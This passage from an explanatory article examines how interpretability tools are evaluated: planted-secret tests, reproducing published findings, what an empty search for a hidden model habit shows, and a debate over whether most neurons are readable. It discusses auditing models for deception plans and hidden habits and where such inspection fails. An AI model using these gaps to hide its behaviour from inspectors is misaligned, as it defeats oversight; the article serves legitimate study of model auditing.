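Researchers can test a tool on models with planted secrets, counting how many it finds and how many it reports that aren't there. This would give them figures like the 80% and 1% in the example above. But these rates measure the tool's overall accuracy and can't confirm a particular finding. They may also be too optimistic, because planted secrets tend to stand out.

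Another option is to test whether a tool can reproduce published discoveries. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and had it work out what individual parts of language models do in six tasks that human experts had already studied. Its explanations matched the experts' fairly well. But the agent seemed to remember at least one of the published studies, and it could guess some other answers from superficial clues.

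The experts' answers weren't entirely reliable either. One study had described part of a small model as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested that part on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A tool that disagreed with the published label could therefore have been right.

Researchers can test a concept that has no name by seeing whether people learn to use it from examples, as grandmasters did with AlphaZero's chess plans. Success suggests that the examples have something learnable in common, but people might have learned a simpler rule that gives the same answers instead of what the network represents.

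**Testing the claim in the world.** If interpreting a network suggests that a certain sound predicts the death of a colony, beekeepers can record new hives and see which colonies survive until spring. This is the only one of these checks that can show whether such a claim is true of bees, but it shows very little about the network. A verbaliser could make up a link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease that isn't in the network, and a clinical trial could still confirm it.

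How much an idea's source matters depends on how the idea will be used. A doctor who wants a treatment doesn't need to know whether the model held the idea or the tool made it up, but an auditor who accuses a model of planning to deceive people does. Even the doctor can't run 116 trials to find 16 useful results, though, so cheaper checks have to remove most of the false alarms first.

### What an empty search shows

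How much an empty result tells an inspector depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some hidden habit. If the search would find the habit 80% of the time, and never reports one that isn't there, an empty result lowers the chance to 17%:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

But the habit might show in the activations only when the model reads a certain kind of text, and the search might have a one in ten chance of including any. The search would then find the habit 8% of the time, and an empty result would lower the chance that the model has the habit only from 50% to 48%.

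An inspector rarely knows which of these situations applies. The tool may be reading the wrong layer or the wrong tokens, as happened with NLAs, or its dictionary may have no entry for the habit. Tests with planted secrets can give a detection rate, but mainly for secrets that resemble the planted ones. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah as saying that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If so, a detection rate measured on the observable part would not apply to the rest.

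Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's thoughts will take a lack of alarming descriptions as proof that nothing is wrong. A search that finds nothing is informative only if inspectors know how much of the network it covered.

### What if people could read nearly every neuron?

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata challenges the common view that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) quotes his claim that almost the whole network is interpretable if people look closely enough.

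One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects a pointed V shape, though researchers had long treated it as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. He argues that neurons often respond to one thing at first and come to respond to related things during training. For example, a neuron in a language model might respond to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

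In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main function, about 7% have two, and 2–4% are unexplained. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of them in 2023. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

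As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, these figures don't show that the readable share has risen from 1.7% to 90%, because the 90% comes from a different, newer model. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures. It is easy to find something cats and cars have in common after seeing both. A stricter test would be to predict from the label "pointed V shape" which new pictures should activate the neuron and which, such as rounded cars, shouldn't.

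Independent work supports a narrower version of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that describing a language model's computation takes about as few active neurons as SAE features. This suggests that researchers may not always need a separate dictionary, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the technical paper describing his language-model experiments hasn't come out yet. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer.

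If the claim held up, it would help most with omissions. A network has a fixed number of neurons, so an inspector could say what share had a tested label and list the ones that didn't. Nobody can currently list the entries missing from an SAE's dictionary. Inspectors could also read the labels of neurons that were inactive during a conversation. They might learn that a model knows about Byzantine coins without asking it about them, provided the texts used for labelling had mentioned such coins.

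Labeling every neuron still wouldn't produce a list of everything the model knows or can do. If 3% of the neurons in a network the size of GPT-2 XL were unexplained, that would be about 9,000 neurons. A label for a neuron's main response might also omit a weaker one that matters in rare cases, and many facts and abilities depend on neurons working together. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, could in principle be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so a tool with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 470 million of them.
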